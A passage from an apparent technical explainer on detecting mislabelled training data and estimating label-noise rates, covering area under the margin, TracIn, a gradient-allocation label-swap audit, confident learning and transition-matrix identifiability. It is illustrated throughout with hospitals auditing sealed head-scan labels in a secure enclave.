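Instead of choosing one moment, a detector can average over many. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, use the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The margin at epoch t is the logit of the observed label minus the largest other logit, and the area under the margin (AUM) is its average over T epochs:

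AUM = (1/T) × sum over t of [z_y(t) − largest z_c(t) with c ≠ y]

Three invented scans show the effect.

| Scan | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | AUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, right label | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Hard, right label | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Wrong label | −3 | −4 | −1 | 2 | −1.5 |

By epoch 4 the wrong label has a margin of 2, not far below the hard scan's 3, but its average still reflects the earlier epochs. Pleiss and colleagues also stop training before the learning rate is first reduced, roughly halfway through a normal run, because networks do most of their memorising after that point.

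Zero is not a reliable AUM cut-off. When 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled examples had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues set the cut-off using deliberately mislabelled examples, a technique that hospitals could use too. With uniformly random errors, precision and recall were at least 90% at high noise rates. The method did worst on datasets with many classes and few errors.

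TracIn uses gradients. The gradient of an example's loss is a list with one number per weight, giving how strongly and in which direction the loss responds to that weight. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, define the influence of a training example z on another example z′ as the total reduction in the loss of z′ from the training steps that used z. Replaying every step would be impractical, so they approximate it from k checkpoints, saved copies of the model:

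TracIn(z, z′) = sum over checkpoints i of η_i × ∇ℓ(w_i, z) · ∇ℓ(w_i, z′)

Here w_i are the weights at checkpoint i, η_i is the size of the training steps around it, and the dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The search for wrong labels uses the case z′ = z, which gives an example's influence on itself. This self-influence is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths, and it is large for an example that had to pull the model towards its label without help from similar examples.

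Garima and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, changing 10% of the labels to the wrong class that a trained model found most plausible. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the errors, against less than half for two rival methods. The training set has 50,000 images, so the top fifth is a list of 10,000 with over 4,000 wrong labels, a precision of just over 40%. They assumed that a person would go through the list. If no one can, deleting every image on it would also remove up to 6,000 that are correctly labelled.

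The choice of checkpoints also matters. Late checkpoints contribute little because the gradients have become small. In the same experiment, the checkpoint from epoch 30 ranked many mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the one from epoch 150 ranked many mislabelled trucks there. The hospitals would have to set the checkpoint schedule in the approved code without knowing which kinds of bleed the model learns late.

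### Memorisation

*Does Learning Require Memorization?*, a 2019 paper, measures memorisation by how much an example's own label affects the model's prediction for it. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) writes this out as

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained with i predicts y_i] − Pr[a model trained without i predicts y_i]

The loss from ordinary training relates to the first term, and an out-of-fold prediction estimates the second, except that it leaves out a whole fold instead of one example. Suppose a scan showing a subdural bleed is labelled "no bleed". A model that has memorised the label might give it a probability of 0.99, while a model trained without the scan gives it 0.04. The error is then undetectable from the loss, but the out-of-fold prediction hints at it. Memorisation alone doesn't prove that the label is wrong, because models also have to memorise correct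 labels on unusual examples.

Li, Fan and colleagues, who designed the label-swap audit described below, measured how much information about wrong labels memorisation removes. They used the "worst" label set from CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by people. This set keeps a wrong label whenever any of three annotators gave one, and about 40% of its labels are wrong. After two epochs, the predictions of a pretrained vision transformer disagreed with 39.5% of the labels in a sample in which 39.4% were wrong. After 40 epochs, they disagreed with 0.6%, which would lead anyone relying on the disagreements to conclude that the data were almost clean.

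They compared scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between epochs 2 and 40, the AUC of the loss fell from 0.980 to 0.757. For that transformer and a second network, the loss, the gradient length and the self-influence at the final checkpoint all ended with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.76.

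*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which examines CIFAR-10N, found that networks memorise human errors more readily than planted errors with the same transition matrix, because people tend to mislabel images that really are misleading. The figures from Li, Fan and colleagues fit this. In the finished transformer, the loss had an AUC of 0.929 with 20% planted random errors, but only 0.842 with 17% human errors. Tests with random errors therefore probably overstate how well a loss-based detector would find radiologists' mistakes.

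### Catching errors before the model memorises them

The simplest remedy is to record the loss early in training. In seven of the eight comparisons that Li, Fan and colleagues report, the loss after two epochs separated wrong labels from right ones better than their own audit of the finished model did. Code in an enclave controls the whole training run, so it could easily save these early losses.

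It is hard to know which point in training counts as "early". On Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, two epochs were too few. The models predicted fewer than half of their training labels, and even the label-swap audit flagged 53% of the examples when 40% were mislabelled. On photographs of 1,000 species, where the wrong labels named related species, the model had already fitted 23% of the wrong labels after two epochs.

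The enclave can at least release the share of observed labels that the model predicts, which reveals nothing about any single scan. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the model predicts 98% of all labels, it must have fitted at least three fifths of the errors, because it disagrees with only 2% of the labels. The hospitals would have to guess the error rate, but a share close to 100% is a warning even without it.

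Another remedy is a loss function that puts less pressure on the model to fit suspicious labels. With cross-entropy, the loss changes fastest where the probability of the label is lowest, so wrong labels exert a strong pull. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, test two alternatives, with p as the probability of the observed label:

Blurry loss = −p^γ × log p

Piecewise-zero loss = 0 if p ≤ c, and −log p otherwise

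Piecewise-zero loss ignores an example when the model gives its label a probability p of c or less. Blurry loss pushes the model away from the label when p is below e^(−1/γ), which is 0.14 for γ = 0.5. Either loss would also ignore correct labels if used from the start of training, so Pellegrino and colleagues begin with ordinary cross-entropy. For piecewise-zero loss, they do this for one epoch.

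They also used these losses to train the models behind confident learning. A robust loss can help there because errors elsewhere in the training data still affect an out-of-fold prediction. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, both new losses raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.91. An older robust loss, generalised cross-entropy, did almost as well with its recommended setting. With 10% errors, the gain was smaller, from 0.74 to 0.79.

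The best values of γ and c rose with the noise rate, and the researchers found them by trying several and comparing the results with the errors they had planted. Hospitals with sealed data can't do that, so results from a fixed setting are a fairer guide to what they could expect. A fixed setting can make detection worse. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with 10% errors, generalised cross-entropy lowered F1 from 0.82 to 0.74. With AUM in place of confident learning, piecewise-zero loss with one fixed setting raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 at 10% errors, but lowered it at 40%.

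Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities after training, so that labels given a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) applied it to small loss, AUM and two detectors based on out-of-sample predictions. Uncalibrated models tend to be underconfident about small classes, so the detectors flag too many examples from those classes. Across 19 text and tabular datasets, calibration removed this imbalance, and filtering with the calibrated scores produced better final classifiers for all four detectors.

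A few dozen trusted examples were enough for some benefit, and the gains levelled off in the hundreds. The hospitals could have two radiologists label a hundred scans together before sealing the rest. When the calibration set was as noisy as the training data, the results were on average no better than without calibration, though not significantly worse. The experiments also used clean validation labels to decide how many examples to remove, so they relied on more clean labels than those in the calibration set.

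### The label-swap audit

None of this helps someone who receives a finished model and its training data but no earlier checkpoints. The label-swap audit is for that case. It uses only how an example's gradient is distributed over the weights and ignores the gradient's size, which shrinks as the model fits the label.

Let g_i(y) be the gradient of the loss for example i if its label were y, restricted to certain weights in the last four blocks of the network. The gradient allocation is

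q_i(y) = |g_i(y)| ÷ (sum of the entries of |g_i(y)|)

For a gradient of (−0.02, 0.06, 0.02) over three weights, the allocation is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). If every entry becomes a hundred times smaller, the allocation stays the same.

The code then averages the allocations of all examples with observed label c to get a class mean μ_c. It measures how well an allocation fits a label by its cosine similarity to the class means, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions:

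m_i(y) = cos(q_i(y), μ_y) − largest cos(q_i(y), μ_c) with c ≠ y

When y is the observed label, the code leaves example i out of its own class mean. It also finds the other class a_i whose mean is most similar, recomputes the allocation as if a_i were the label, and flags the example if

m_i(a_i) > m_i(y_i)

An epidural scan mislabelled "subdural" might have an allocation with a similarity of 0.70 to the subdural mean and 0.74 to the epidural mean, a margin of −0.04. With the label changed to "epidural", the similarities might be 0.85 to the epidural mean and 0.68 to the next closest, a margin of 0.17. Because the change raises the margin, the code flags the scan and proposes "epidural". An unusual but correctly labelled scan can also have a margin of −0.04, but it keeps its label if the change lowers the margin to −0.10. The comparison needs no threshold or clean examples.

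#### Why the signal survives

For cross-entropy, the gradient splits into two factors:

∇ℓ_i(y) = −(1 − p_y) × ∇φ_i(y)

Here φ_i(y) is the logit of label y minus a weighted average of the other logits, with the weights held fixed. While the model memorises a wrong label, p_y may rise from 0.05 to 0.99, and the first factor falls from 0.95 to 0.01. This factor multiplies every entry equally, so it cancels when the code computes the allocation. The loss and the gradient length both lose their signal, because the loss depends only on p_y and the gradient length contains this factor.

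The proof covers only that factor. The model's weights also change during training, and ∇φ changes with them, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that the allocation still points to the true class. Li, Fan and colleagues give a further reason. A layer's gradient combines the incoming activations, which depend on the image, with the backpropagated error signal, which depends on the label. A mislabelled epidural scan combines epidural activations with a subdural error signal, so its gradient matches neither class well until the swap makes the activations and error signal agree.

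This works only if the activations still look epidural after memorisation. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) found that memorising wrong labels made features from a network's last block less useful for a new task, while features from earlier blocks mostly stayed as useful. The audit shows the same pattern on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, with an AUC of 0.618 using only the final classification layer, 0.919 using the last block and 0.965 using the last four. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found that no single layer stands out as the place where memorisation happens, which is another reason to read several. Without dividing out the size, the AUC was 0.784.

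#### What it finds and misses

After the models had fitted nearly all of the wrong labels, scores based on the allocation still had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for loss-type scores. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, the number of examples the audit flagged was 54 to 96% of the number of wrong labels. Nearly all of the flags were right, so the number was low because the audit missed errors.

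The audit mostly misses mistakes between similar classes on confusing images. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into families such as trees. On the human labels, the transformer's audit found 28% of the errors within a family and 54% of those between families. Similarity between classes can't be the whole explanation, because when Li, Fan and colleagues randomly chose 40% of the images and changed their labels to another class in the same family, the audit found 64% of the errors. The difference is probably that human errors are instance-dependent, as radiologists' errors probably are too.

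### Against confident learning and TracIn

Across eleven sets of noisy image labels, confident learning had a slightly higher average AUC than the audit (0.969 against 0.958), but the difference was not statistically significant. The audit's flags were more precise (0.94 against 0.85), but it flagged only 74% as many labels as there were errors, while confident learning flagged nearly as many as there were errors. Retraining without the flagged examples gave almost the same accuracy for both methods.

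The averages hide large differences. This table gives the AUC in three situations, with the vision transformer for the images.

| Score | What it needs | Human errors, CIFAR-10N worst | Planted similar-class errors, CIFAR-100 | Text, average of nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Finished model | 0.757 | 0.590 | 0.564 |
| Loss after two epochs | Early checkpoint | 0.980 | Not reported | Not reported |
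| TracIn | Five checkpoints | 0.934 | 0.709 | 0.760 |
| Confident learning | Four extra trainings | 0.967 | 0.691 | Not reported |
| Label-swap audit | Finished model | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.723 |

(AUM was not part of this comparison. It needs the logits from every epoch of a shortened run.)

With planted similar-class errors, the order reverses, and the audit does clearly better than confident learning. Its precision was 95%, compared with 56% for confident learning, while recall was about the same, at 64% for the audit and 67% for confident learning. A probable reason is that out-of-fold models learn a consistent labelling error from the other folds, as the network did with the airplanes labelled "automobile".

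The result reverses at a noise rate close to the hospitals' 5%, where confident learning found more of the errors than the audit did. CIFAR-10H contains labels from many people for each image, and Li, Fan and colleagues trained on one person's label per image, with 5.2% of the labels wrong. Confident learning flagged 4.1% of the examples with a precision of 83%, and so found about two thirds of the errors. The audit found a quarter of them, with a precision of 89%. Confident learning therefore looks better if the radiologists' errors are scattered over difficult scans, and the audit looks better if they regularly label one kind of bleed as another. Radiologists probably make both kinds of error, and none of these experiments used medical images.

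The audit performs much worse on text than on images. Its average AUC on text was 0.723, although it beat the other scores that use only the finished model in all nine settings. When a RoBERTa language model had fitted news articles with human labels, 37% of which were wrong, the audit found only about 2% of the errors. Hospitals that pooled written radiology reports could easily take such a short list of flags as a sign that their data was good. TracIn's average was somewhat higher, though not significantly, and it requires saved checkpoints from training.

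### Running the audit without handing over the data

Inside an enclave, the audit can run as one program. It needs little computing time and uses memory mainly to store the class means. For the transformer, each mean has about three million entries, but using a random tenth of the entries gave nearly identical results.

Li, Fan and colleagues also describe a version that splits the work between the data's owner and an auditor, so that the data stay with the owner. The owner holds the model, the examples and the labels, and first adds up the allocations for each of the K classes. In a second pass, the owner computes how each example's allocations under the observed label and under the closest other label overlap with each class sum. For each example, the auditor receives these 2K overlaps, the squared lengths of the two allocations and the two labels. That is 2K + 4 numbers, or 10 per scan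 with three classes. The auditor also receives the length of each class sum and the number of examples in it. Together, these numbers are enough to reproduce every flag exactly, including the step that leaves a scan out of its own class mean.

To test how much information about the images could be recovered from these numbers, the researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from them. On average, the reconstructions were no closer to the originals than the mean image of the class. They could be used to pick out the right image among 1,000 in 0.67% of cases, compared with 3.0% for reconstructions from the model's final features and 0.1% by chance, so the numbers do carry some information about individual images. The researchers didn't test whether an outsider could use the numbers to work out that a given patient was in the training data, which hospitals would want to know before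 sharing the numbers.

The scheme assumes the data has one owner, so ten hospitals would need to adapt it. If each hospital used only its own class means, a hospital where most epidural scans carry the label "subdural" would compare its mislabelled scans with means computed from those same scans. About 50 examples per class were enough in the experiments, but a small hospital may have fewer epidural scans than that. Pooling the class sums would help with both problems, but the hospitals would have to share more than they would in the published version.

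The split version also relies on the owner to compute the numbers correctly. A hospital that wanted to hide bad labels could make up the numbers. Running the owner's half in an enclave would prevent this, because attestation lets the auditor check which program produced the numbers. The hospital would still choose which scans and labels to put in.

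## What the noise rate can and cannot be inferred from

If the ten hospitals knew their noise rate, they could set a cut-off for loss-based flags and better judge whether a model had memorised wrong labels. Confident learning estimates the rate, but like every method that starts from the observed labels, it relies on assumptions about how labels go wrong. Under a fairly mild assumption, the labels can give an upper limit on the noise rate, but they can't rule out a rate of zero.

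### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose the sealed data include 1,000 head scans that look practically alike, 800 labelled 1 ("bleed") and 200 labelled 0 ("no bleed"). Perhaps all 1,000 patients had a bleed and the radiologists missed a fifth of them, in which case the noise rate is 20%. Or perhaps 800 patients had a bleed, 200 had a harmless calcification that looks the same, and the radiologists labelled everyone correctly using later scans that never reached the enclave, in which case the noise rate is zero. The enclave contains the same images and labels either way, so no program running there can determine which noise rate is correct.

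A quantity is identifiable if different values of it always lead to different data. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, write this as

P_θ ≠ P_θ′ whenever θ ≠ θ′

Here θ is the transition matrix together with the true class probabilities, and P_θ is the distribution of observed labels they produce. The two worlds have different θ but the same P_θ, so the noise rate is not identifiable. More data would not help, because a million similar scans would only give a more precise estimate of the 80%, which is the same in both worlds.

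The truth can also lie between the extremes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 70% of an image's labels are positive. The image may be certainly positive, with 30% of its labels wrong, which gives a noise rate of 30%. Or it may be positive with probability 0.7, with labels wrong for 10% of positives and 23.3% of negatives, which gives a noise rate of 14%.

### Why the equation has several solutions

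Let c_x(k) be the probability that a scan that looks like x truly belongs to class k, and q_x(j) the probability that it carries the label j. In terms of the transition matrix T,

q_x(j) = sum over k of T[k][j] × c_x(k)

The data provide information only about q. Both factors on the right are unknown, and *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) points out that many pairs of factors can have the same product.

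To see why, suppose labels go wrong in two stages, first by misreading (matrix U) and then by mistyping (matrix V), so that T = UV. Someone could treat the misread classes as the truth and call only the mistyping noise:

c′_x(l) = sum over k of U[k][l] × c_x(k)

q_x(j) = sum over l of V[l][j] × c′_x(l)

The pair (V, c′) fits the labels exactly as well as (T, c). If U = T, then V has no errors, so one solution is always that every label is correct.

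Seeing many kinds of scan doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the hospitals have three kinds, labelled "bleed" 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, and that labels go wrong equally often in both directions, at a rate e. Then q = e + (1 − 2e) × c, and each row of this table fits the data:

| Error rate e | True share of bleeds, first kind | Second kind | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
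| 10% | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every noise rate between 0 and 20% fits as well. A rate of 25% is too high, because the first kind would need a true share of 1.1, and a share cannot exceed 1.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Every row of the table already assumes class-conditional noise, so this assumption isn't enough to identify the noise rates. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) likewise finds that the rates are unidentifiable under this assumption without further structure. The assumption is also doubtful for radiologists' errors.

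Assuming a dominant diagonal rules out the last row, in which the radiologists usually label a bleed "no bleed" and vice versa. The hospitals can probably assume this, except for a subtle kind of bleed that most radiologists miss. Even under this assumption, the noise rate in the table could be anything from 0 to 20%.

Anchor points narrow that range to a single value. An anchor point for class k is an example that certainly belongs to k, so c_x(k) = 1. (The tests for class-conditional noise mentioned earlier use the same term for nearly the opposite, an example that could belong to either of two classes.) At an anchor point only one term of the sum is nonzero, so q_x(j) = T[k][j]. If the first and third kinds of scan are anchor points, the error rate must be 20%. The usual method is to find the scan with the highest estimated probability of the label "epidural" and use that scan's label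 probabilities as the epidural row of the matrix.

For the hospitals, this method can overestimate or underestimate the error rate. Suppose even the clearest epidural scan has a 10% chance of showing a subdural bleed. With the matrix from the first section, its probability of being labelled "epidural" is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725, so the method gives an error rate of 27.5% instead of 20%. Now suppose true anchor points exist, but radiologists mislabel 5% of the unmistakable epidural scans and 35% of the difficult ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is again 20%, but the method gives 5% because the scans clear enough to be anchor points are also the easiest to label. Without true labels, the hospitals can't tell which of these biases is larger.

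### When every scan can have its own error rate

Under instance-dependent noise, T becomes T_x, a separate matrix for each scan, and even less is identifiable. Take the scans with 80% "bleed" labels and assume any true share of bleeds at all, say 35%. A matrix that gives both true classes the label "bleed" with probability 0.8 fits perfectly. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, make the same point for images that carry several labels. (The rows of the matrix in their published formula don't generally add up to 1, but a matrix with identical rows proves the point.)

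Labels that have nothing to do with the truth are unrealistic, of course. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, allow instance-dependent noise but assume that for every image and every true class, the correct label is more likely than any other. This is enough for an upper limit. For any classifier f,

P(label is correct | x) = sum over k of c_x(k) × T_x[k][k] ≥ sum over k of c_x(k) × T_x[k][f(x)] = P(label is f(x) | x)

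The labels are therefore correct at least as often as they match the classifier's predictions. If a classifier's predictions differ from 8% of the labels on scans it has not trained on, at most 8% of the labels are wrong, apart from sampling error. The hospitals could compute this disagreement rate in the enclave and release it without exposing any scan.

The upper limit may not hold when the assumption is false. If radiologists label 70% of thin bleeds "no bleed", a model learns to predict "no bleed" for them and disagrees with only 30% of those labels, although 70% are wrong. The assumption also gives no lower limit, since a matrix without errors satisfies it.

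Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels per scan, all with the same error probabilities, are necessary and sufficient to identify T_x up to a swap of the class names, as long as the labels carry some information about every class. Counting unknowns shows why, at least with two classes. The three unknowns are the chance of a bleed and the two error rates. One label per scan gives one number, the share labelled "bleed". Two labels give two numbers, the share of scans with two "bleed" labels and the share with none, and three labels give three.

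Two independent readings of each scan would be enough to distinguish the two worlds from the start of this section. The readings would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of scans if all the patients had bleeds, and on none if every label was correct. But pairs of readings can't distinguish all possible worlds. The theorem also requires the probabilities of the different combinations of labels, so the hospitals would need three readings of each of many similar scans, not just one, by equally error-prone radiologists who had not seen each other's labels.

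With only one label per scan, an algorithm can borrow labels from the two most similar scans, but it must assume that all three share the same true class and error probabilities. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that the true classes matched for over 99% of images when similarity was measured with a network trained on correct labels, but for only around 80% when the network was trained on noisy ones. With sealed data, only noisy labels are available for training, unless the code learns what makes scans similar without using labels. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, features learned without labels cut the average error per matrix entry from 8.4 to 2.5 percentage points. The assumption remains untested, and for the 1,000 look-alike scans it rules out the ambiguous world from the start.

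Other methods restrict how T_x can vary. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists examples: limits on the noise rate, errors tied to parts of an image, and outside information about the matrix. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume that similar images have similar matrices. This is plausible for head scans, but on its own it can't distinguish the two worlds, because in each world all the look-alike scans have the same matrix.

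*MIND* (2026) assumes a small number of error patterns, each with a region of images where only that pattern occurs. Its identifiability theorem assumes these regions exist, and the network then learns to construct them. The hospitals could not check whether a region the network constructed matched a real pattern of radiologists' errors.

### Estimators that relax the need for anchor points

Even when anchor points exist, estimating the matrix from them requires an accurate q_x at a single scan. Zhang and colleagues show that networks trained on noisy labels tend to be overconfident and give probabilities that the true matrix could not have produced. If the network gives the best epidural scan a probability of 0.95 for its label when the correct value is 0.80, the estimated error rate is 5% instead of 20%.

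*Dual T* (2020) replaces part of this estimate with counting. It treats the model's most probable class as an intermediate label, counts which observed labels occur with it, and combines these counts with a matrix taken from the model's probabilities at the anchor points. The method still needs anchor points, and *Dual T* notes that no method was guaranteed to find them with more than two classes.

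Zhang and colleagues assume that anchor points exist somewhere in the data but do not search for them. They train the classifier and the matrix together, favouring solutions in which the predicted true-class probabilities of different images are as far apart as possible. In the table above, this selects the row with 20% errors, where the clearest scans have probabilities of 1 and 0. The estimate converges to the true matrix if the assumption holds and there are enough data.

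*Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) makes a weaker assumption. With three classes, each scan's observed-label probabilities are a point inside a triangle whose corners are the rows of T. Infinitely many triangles enclose the points, and the method chooses the smallest. Anchor points would lie on the corners, but even without them the smallest triangle is the right one if the scans are "sufficiently scattered", which roughly means that they spread far enough along all three sides. A scan lies on a side if it certainly doesn't belong to one of the classes, for example if it definitely shows a bleed but the bleed could be subdural or epidural. The hospitals probably have more scans like this than anchor points. With only two classes, "bleed" and "no bleed", however, the condition is no weaker than requiring anchor points.

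*A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning* (Lin, Pi and colleagues) describes estimators with and without anchor points as variants of this search for the smallest enclosing shape. A small shape corresponds to a noisy matrix, so these methods tend to count ambiguity as error whenever the data allow it.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how far off the estimate can be. They added no errors to CIFAR-100 and ran two versions of their method that differ only in how they update the matrix. One version estimated an average error rate of 1.6% per class and the other 22%, yet both classifiers had a test accuracy of 70%. A hospital with two such estimates could not use the classifiers' accuracy to choose between them.

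Nor does a correct matrix by itself protect a model from wrong labels. Feng and colleagues gave a standard correction method, forward correction, the exact matrix used to corrupt the labels. This method trains the model's true-class probabilities p so that, after passing through T, they match the observed labels:

loss = −log(sum over k of T[k][observed label] × p(k))

Test accuracy rose at first, then fell to the level of training with no correction. For a single example, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the class most likely to produce the observed label. When the noise matrix has a dominant diagonal, that class is usually the observed label, so a large network can still memorise the errors.

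### Selecting scans and counting their labels

In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) give what they believe is the first error bound for a transition-matrix estimator that holds for a finite dataset. Their method counts labels in a group of scans instead of estimating probabilities at one scan. It assumes class-conditional noise and works on one class at a time.

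For the epidural class, the code splits the scans into two halves. It trains a classifier on the first half to separate scans labelled "epidural" from all others. It then ranks the second half by the classifier's score and accepts the scans above a threshold. It chooses the threshold that gives the highest share of "epidural" labels among the accepted scans, subject to a minimum number accepted. The share of each label among the accepted scans gives the estimated epidural row. If the code accepts 40 scans, of which 32 are labelled "epidural", 7 "subdural" and 1 "no bleed", the row is 0.80, 0.175 and 0.025.

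If all the accepted scans are truly epidural, these frequencies differ from the true row only by chance. For a selection rule fixed before the counting, the bound on the largest error in row j is

largest error ≤ C × (R + ε) + √(2 ln(K/δ) ÷ m)

C = 2 ÷ (T[j][j] − largest T[k][j] with k ≠ j)

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. K is the number of classes. The table uses the hospitals' matrix, a δ of 0.05 and invented values for R and ε.

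| Term | Meaning | Epidural example | Measurable in the enclave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Condition number: how strongly impurity in the selected group can distort the estimate | 2 ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 2.67 | No, it depends on the true matrix |
| R | Share of accepted scans from other true classes under the best possible rule that accepts enough scans | 0.02 | No, it requires true labels |
| ε | Extra share of accepted scans with other observed labels, compared with the best possible rule | 0.01 | No, the best rule is unknown |
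| m | Number of accepted scans | 40 | Yes |

The first part of the bound is 2.67 × 0.03 = 0.08, and the second is √(2 ln 60 ÷ 40) = 0.45. The estimate of 0.80 could therefore be off by as much as 0.53, which makes it almost useless to the hospitals. If they had 100,000 scans and the code accepted 2,000, the second part would drop to 0.06 and the total to 0.14, so the epidural error rate would lie between 6% and 34%. Adding even more scans would shrink only the second part.

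These figures are optimistic, because the method chooses its threshold on the same scans whose labels it counts. The bound that allows for this choice replaces the second part with

√(1000 × (ln(8n) + ln(4K/δ)) ÷ m)

where n is the number of scans in the second half. For the hospitals this is about 19, although no entry of the matrix can be off by more than 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take more than two million accepted scans. A second version of the algorithm trains a series of classifiers with different penalties for rejecting a scan. Its bound is much tighter, with a second part of 0.60 for 40 accepted scans and 0.08 for 2,000 if it tries 20 penalties.

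Small samples also bias the threshold. De Juan and colleagues set the minimum number of accepted scans to a two-hundredth of the dataset, which would be five for the hospitals. If the five top-ranked scans are all epidural and 20% of epidural scans are mislabelled, the chance that all five are labelled "epidural" is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The code would then estimate that no epidural scan is mislabelled. One remedy is to plot the share of "epidural" labels against the number of accepted scans. The share typically fluctuates at first, levels off near the true value and then drops as other classes enter. The code should accept as many scans as possible before the drop. An enclave could release this curve, but with instance-dependent noise the level part would show the error rate of the easiest scans.

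The gain over reading a single anchor point is largest when the data have many features. In the worst case, the error of an estimate at one point shrinks only as n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. With α = 1 and d = 16, a thousand times more data reduces the error by about a third. The counting term shrinks as one over the square root of the number of accepted scans, whatever the number of features.

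In experiments with planted class-conditional noise, the new method usually did better than the anchor-point method. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, the average error per matrix entry was 0.006 for the version with penalties and 0.009 for anchor points. With 45% of each class flipped to a single other class, the errors were 0.015 and 0.029. These flips raise C from 2.6 to 20, because a given label is then almost as likely to come from one class as from another. On the smallest dataset, which has 6,435 examples, anchor points did slightly better with the same flips when both methods used random forests (an error of 0.039, against 0.044 for the new method). The hospitals have even fewer scans, and confusion between two kinds of bleed is closer to flips than to symmetric noise. De Juan and colleagues also warn that the method may work poorly with small classes, and only a tenth of the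 hospitals' scans are epidural.

The hospitals can't measure C, ε or R. They could approximate C by inserting the estimated matrix, though this is circular, and they could reduce ε by training better classifiers. But R depends on whether the images determine the true class, which is what differs between the two worlds. If the code accepts only the look-alike scans with 80% "bleed" labels, it estimates that 20% of bleeds are mislabelled. In the first world, R is 0 and the estimate is right. In the second, R is 0.2, C is 2 and no label is wrong. The guarantee still holds in the second world because the first part of the bound rises to 0.4, but the hospitals couldn't tell that it had risen.

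## What a flag is worth when nobody confirms it

The hospitals can't determine their noise rate, so they can't know how far to trust a flag. If few labels are wrong, even a good detector's flags will fall mostly on correct ones.

Write ρ for the noise rate, R for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of correct labels that the detector flags. Of all the examples, a share ρR are mislabelled and flagged, and a share (1 − ρ)f are correctly labelled and flagged. Precision is therefore

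P = ρR ÷ (ρR + (1 − ρ)f)

Suppose a detector flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. This is what it would do with 1,000 scans at three noise rates:

| Noise rate | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. At a noise rate of 1%, it flags about 58 scans, of which 9 are mislabelled, compared with 35 of 60 in the earlier example.

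The same formula is simpler in odds. The odds that a flagged label is wrong equal the odds that a randomly chosen label is wrong, multiplied by R/f, which is 18 here. To keep precision at 82% when the noise rate falls from 20% to 1%, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.2%.

In practice R and f also change with the noise rate, because the model learns from the same labels. Li, Fan and colleagues ran confident learning on CIFAR-100 with planted random errors. Their figures imply a recall of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 7% when 20% of the labels were wrong. When 60% were wrong, recall was slightly lower and the false-alarm rate rose to 15%, but precision still increased from 76% to 90% because there were more errors to find.

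Noise rates can also differ greatly within one dataset. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reviewed all 400,000 document pages and found error rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The detector in the table would have a precision of 22% on the résumés and 89% on the letters. Likewise, a flagged scan from a hospital that labels carefully would be less likely to be mislabelled than one from a careless hospital.

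### The right total from the wrong labels

Li, Fan and colleagues call the share of examples that a detector flags its reading, because it can serve as an estimate of the noise rate. The number of flagged wrong labels among N examples can be written in two ways, as precision times the number of flags or as recall times the number of wrong labels:

P × reading × N = R × ρ × N

so

reading = ρ × R ÷ P

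For the hospitals' 60 flags, this gives 0.05 × 0.70 ÷ 0.583 = 0.06. The reading equals the noise rate whenever precision equals recall, even if both are low. This happens when the number of correct labels the detector flags equals the number of wrong labels it misses.

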